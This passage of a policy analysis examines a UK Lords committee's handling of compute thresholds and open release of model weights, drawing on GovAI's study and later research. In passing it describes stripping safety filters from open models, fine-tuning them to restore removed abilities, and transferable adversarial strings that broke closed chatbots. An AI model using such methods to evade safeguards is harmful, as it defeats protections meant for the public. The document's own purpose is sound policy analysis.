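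Epoch supplied numbers that the Committee needed and could credit to a named source. GovAI's proposals on compute, by contrast, were usable only if the Committee decided that compute should be regulated.

### Do thresholds track risk?

The main objection to a compute threshold is that training compute can become a poor guide to what a model can do. Algorithms improve, so developers can get the same performance from fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, and a model took 10^26 FLOP to train today, an equally capable model would take a quarter of that in two years, well below the old American threshold. A model can also perform better if it uses more compute on each question after training, for example by reasoning for longer, and a training threshold does not count this extra compute.

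Egan and Heim answered the point about algorithms by proposing regular reviews of the threshold. The government would lower it if training became more efficient, or raise it if society became better at coping with the risks. Their scheme excluded compute used after training, but they thought such compute might become a separate tool of regulation.

Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI defended compute thresholds more fully in *Training Compute Thresholds* (May 2024). They accept that thresholds are imperfect and insufficient, but regard them as the best tool available for deciding which models to examine more closely. Tests of a model's abilities or figures on its number of users can then supplement the threshold. They also favour more research on "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms.

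This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a closer look can clear them. It is less convincing for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, since nobody may examine them. But if a duty to test depends on capability alone, someone has to test a model to find out whether the duty applies. The Committee, which leaned towards capability, did not explain how to avoid this problem. A compute threshold would have given its proposed testing system an initial way to choose which models to test.

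### Thresholds and public compute in 2025–26

Compute thresholds outlasted the US order. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, including models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, began to apply in August 2025. The following month, California adopted a law on frontier models that sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Britain had no equivalent threshold in law at the end of 2025, though *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) mentions that a future British bill might include one.

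British policy on supplying compute changed more often. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of planned spending, including the exascale supercomputer and the £500 million announced during the Lords inquiry. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 then called for at least 20 times more public AI computing capacity by 2030. The trade association techUK complained in *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the plan did not mention the exascale programme and that the expansion did not seem to be based on a proper understanding of the country's needs. In June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

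The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* followed in July. It presents compute as a platform for "innovation, growth and opportunity", much as the Committee had. Under the roadmap, the government will direct public compute towards national priorities and reserve some for the AI Security Institute, although techUK wanted more detail on how this would work. The reserved share would help the institute study advanced models, but the government could not use it to find out who was training them on private computers.

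## Open release of powerful models

A government that monitors compute may learn who is training a powerful model, but it has little control over the model once its weights are public. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own machines. GovAI published a long study of this problem in 2023, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited it.

### The citation in footnote 237

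The Committee states in paragraph 145 of its report that there is no "undo" function if serious safety or legal problems emerge after a developer releases a model. In footnote 237, it cites *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), credits the study to GovAI and links to the copy on GovAI's website. Twelve of the study's 22 authors were affiliated with GovAI. None listed a post at an AI developer, whereas several authors on GovAI's frontier regulation paper did. The citation does not suggest that GovAI sent the inquiry any evidence, because it refers to published research.

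The wording suggests that someone working on the report had read at least part of the study. Seger and colleagues also write that there is no "undo" function, and that nobody can roll back a published model "if major safety issues emerge". The Committee uses the same image and nearly the same condition, and adds legal compliance. The footnote gives 21 December 2023 as the date of access, more than three weeks after the last hearing. The staff may have found the study while drafting the report, or they may only have been checking links, since many other footnotes give the same date. The Committee does not cite GovAI again, even when it discusses liability, safety tests and standards.

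### What publishing the weights allows

Seger and colleagues call a model open-source if anyone can freely download at least its weights and architecture (the code that sets out its structure). The Committee preferred the term "open access" because people disagree about what counts as open source. Meta, for example, described Llama 2 as open-source, but its licence restricted commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

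A company that keeps its weights private usually offers the model through an online interface, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw access. Publishing the weights weakens this control. Users can run the model without its filters, which for Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, only required deleting one line of code. They can also train the model further, which may restore abilities that the developer had removed or add new ones. And they can use the weights to find attacks on other models. Researchers using Llama 2 and another open model found strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked against GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were private.

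Running an openly released model costs far less than building one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model had cost $1.7–3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour.

Open release is irreversible because the developer cannot delete other people's copies or make anyone install a corrected version. Users of ordinary software generally benefit from updates, which fix faults that could harm them. A safety update to an AI model, however, often removes an ability, so someone who wants to misuse the model has reason to keep the old version. A leak has much the same effect as an open release. Meta at first gave the weights of LLaMA, Llama 2's predecessor, only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them a week later.

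Defenders of openness reply that publication also helps people find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues accept that this is often true of software, where attackers would probably find a flaw anyway and a patch usually removes it. Drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, they argue that AI models are different because researchers poorly understand how advanced models work internally, so repairs take longer and are seldom complete. They call this conclusion tentative, because the balance between attack and defence varies with the model and with what the developer releases. They also do not claim that any model existing at the time was too dangerous to publish.

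### The case for openness

The Committee heard the opposing case from three organisations with an interest in open models. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts such models online, said that openness made models more transparent and let a wider community improve them. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai described a "virtuous circle" in which more people experiment with the technology. The Committee also cited Draief's evidence for the view that open models suited the structure of the British economy. Of the country's roughly 3,170 AI companies, 88 per cent were small or micro businesses.

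At the first hearing, on 12 September 2023, Ben Brooks of Stability AI argued that open models let small firms build products without spending £10 million or £100 million on training (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said a public body could check how an open model performed before using it in an NHS chatbot, and could keep its data in-house rather than send it to a company abroad. But he also expected that developers of the most powerful models would have to put them through a robust evaluation, perhaps before any public release, a position close to GovAI's.

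Seger and colleagues agree that openness has done more good than harm so far. They credit it with outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over the technology. They argue that developers can get much of this benefit in other ways when a model is too dangerous to publish. A developer could give vetted auditors access, or release progressively larger versions through an interface and watch how people misuse them. Safety researchers could use an interface that lets them retrain a model without downloading it. Companies that pass a background check could download the weights, and each copy could carry a unique fingerprint.

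"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" argues that open release probably does little to spread control over frontier AI. Few groups have the chips, data and staff to compete there, and a large company can take outsiders' improvements to its open model back into its own products. The paper suggests involving the public directly, for instance through citizens' assemblies that consider whether a developer should release a model.

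Seger and colleagues acknowledge that, with these substitutes, developers might choose friendly auditors or favour researchers whose work suits their commercial interests. They therefore propose an independent body to decide who gets access, and suggest that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce could take on the role. The Committee did not include this idea in its recommendations. The substitutes also answer only some of Brooks's points. A research interface would not help a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers. A vetted download might, but if the developer decided who qualified, the hospital would still depend on a large company's goodwill.

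### What the Committee concluded

In paragraph 148 the Committee found "a credible security risk" from the rapid and uncontrollable spread of highly capable open models. It had noted that people could already train some open models in six hours for a few hundred dollars. But it thought that banning them entirely would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. The preceding paragraphs suggest that a ban might fail because companies overseas will host many of the models, and because hackers, spies or disgruntled employees may leak closed ones.

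The Committee asked the AI Safety Institute to develop ways of identifying and tracking models after release, standardise what developers should document, and review how far it is safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. In a separate chapter, the Committee recommended that the government make market competition an explicit policy objective, without favouring open or closed models, and ensure that regulation did not stifle low-risk open-access providers.

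The Committee's position is broadly compatible with GovAI's study. Neither proposed a general ban, and Seger and colleagues summarised their approach as "make open-source decisions with care". They wanted detailed standards for when developers should release each component of a model, which resembles the review the Committee requested. They also shared some of the Committee's concern about competition, and warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over rivals.

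The main difference is over what should happen before release. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to carry out a rigorous risk assessment first, in which testers would retrain the model as an attacker might. They argued that if the dangers outweighed the benefits, the developer should not publish the weights, at least until society was better prepared. They did not expect every developer to do this voluntarily, so they wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high. Their options included liability for foreseeable harm, fines, licences, and rules on when a developer may publish a model.

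The Committee's recommendations on open models in paragraph 148 are mostly about research and tracking. The tests it proposed for high-risk models, with powers to suspend a release, would presumably apply to open models too. But it did not say when a developer should keep weights private, and left the institute to study that question. It also did not propose a rule on liability for open models, and asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, to review the issue.

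Irreversibility also weakens the take-down power that the Committee wanted. An order can remove a model from a website but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. The Committee had evidence of this from the LLaMA leak, after which 4chan users reportedly turned the model into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded take-down notices. A power to stop a release in advance would be far more useful against a dangerous open model, and irreversibility is the best argument for it. The Committee recommended such a power, but justified it by the limits of voluntary agreements and existing law.

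### Other sources for the same points

The footnote shows that the Committee knew of GovAI's study, but it is weak evidence that the study changed any conclusion. In the sentence before the citation, the Committee quotes Google DeepMind's written evidence that "the proliferation of capabilities is irreversible". Ian Hogarth, chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, had told members much the same at the first hearing, apparently before the study came out. He warned that open systems can bring "irreversible proliferation", whereas a closed system gives a government something closer to an off switch. His example was image generators that offenders had adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. Even Brooks conceded that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Without GovAI's study, paragraph 145 would probably have lacked a phrase and a footnote but made the same argument.

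The recommendations in paragraph 148 have other possible sources. Bean and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, had suggested that the government require documentation of open models and their datasets. The idea of treating a model's components separately also need not have come from GovAI, because Solaiman had published a scale of release options, from fully closed to fully open. The Committee reproduced this scale, as did Seger and colleagues.

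Stability AI's influence is easier to trace than GovAI's. Brooks had urged ministers to make "open innovation and competition in AI" a stated aim of policy. The Committee quoted this, then recommended making market competition "an explicit policy objective", but left out open innovation. None of the Committee's recommendations on open models follows GovAI's wording so closely.

### The government's reply and later open models

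Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had told the Committee that the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if it could freeze them at their current abilities. He worried about what malicious people might do with the next generation. In her reply of April 2024, Donelan agreed that open models would help competition and innovation, but saw potential risks in open releases of the most powerful ones. She said the government was working with open-source developers so that any future rules would do as little harm as possible to their valuable work.

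On competition, Donelan pointed to a bill that would give the Competition and Markets Authority stronger powers over digital markets. The bill became law in May 2024. She did not commit the government to making competition an explicit objective of its AI policy. Baroness Stowell was not satisfied. The headline of *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* ends with "more action needed on copyright and market competition".

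Open models have become far more capable since then. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed about as well as a closed model that OpenAI had introduced months earlier. The Committee had predicted that open models would spread but probably not overtake the best closed ones within three years. That was still correct in late 2025, when the best open-weight models were some months behind. Such a short gap gives little protection if the danger lies in a particular ability, because an open model may soon acquire it. Seger and colleagues wrote about "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones because a model can still be dangerous after others have overtaken it.

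OpenAI carried out a test much like the one they had recommended before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. The result supports deciding case by case whether to release a model openly, although OpenAI was judging its own product.

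Other research has weakened the assumption that users can easily undo any safeguard in an open model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, some of them at the AI Security Institute, removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they report that the models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering could make more models safe to publish, but a developer has to do it before release and cannot recall the model if the filtering proves inadequate.
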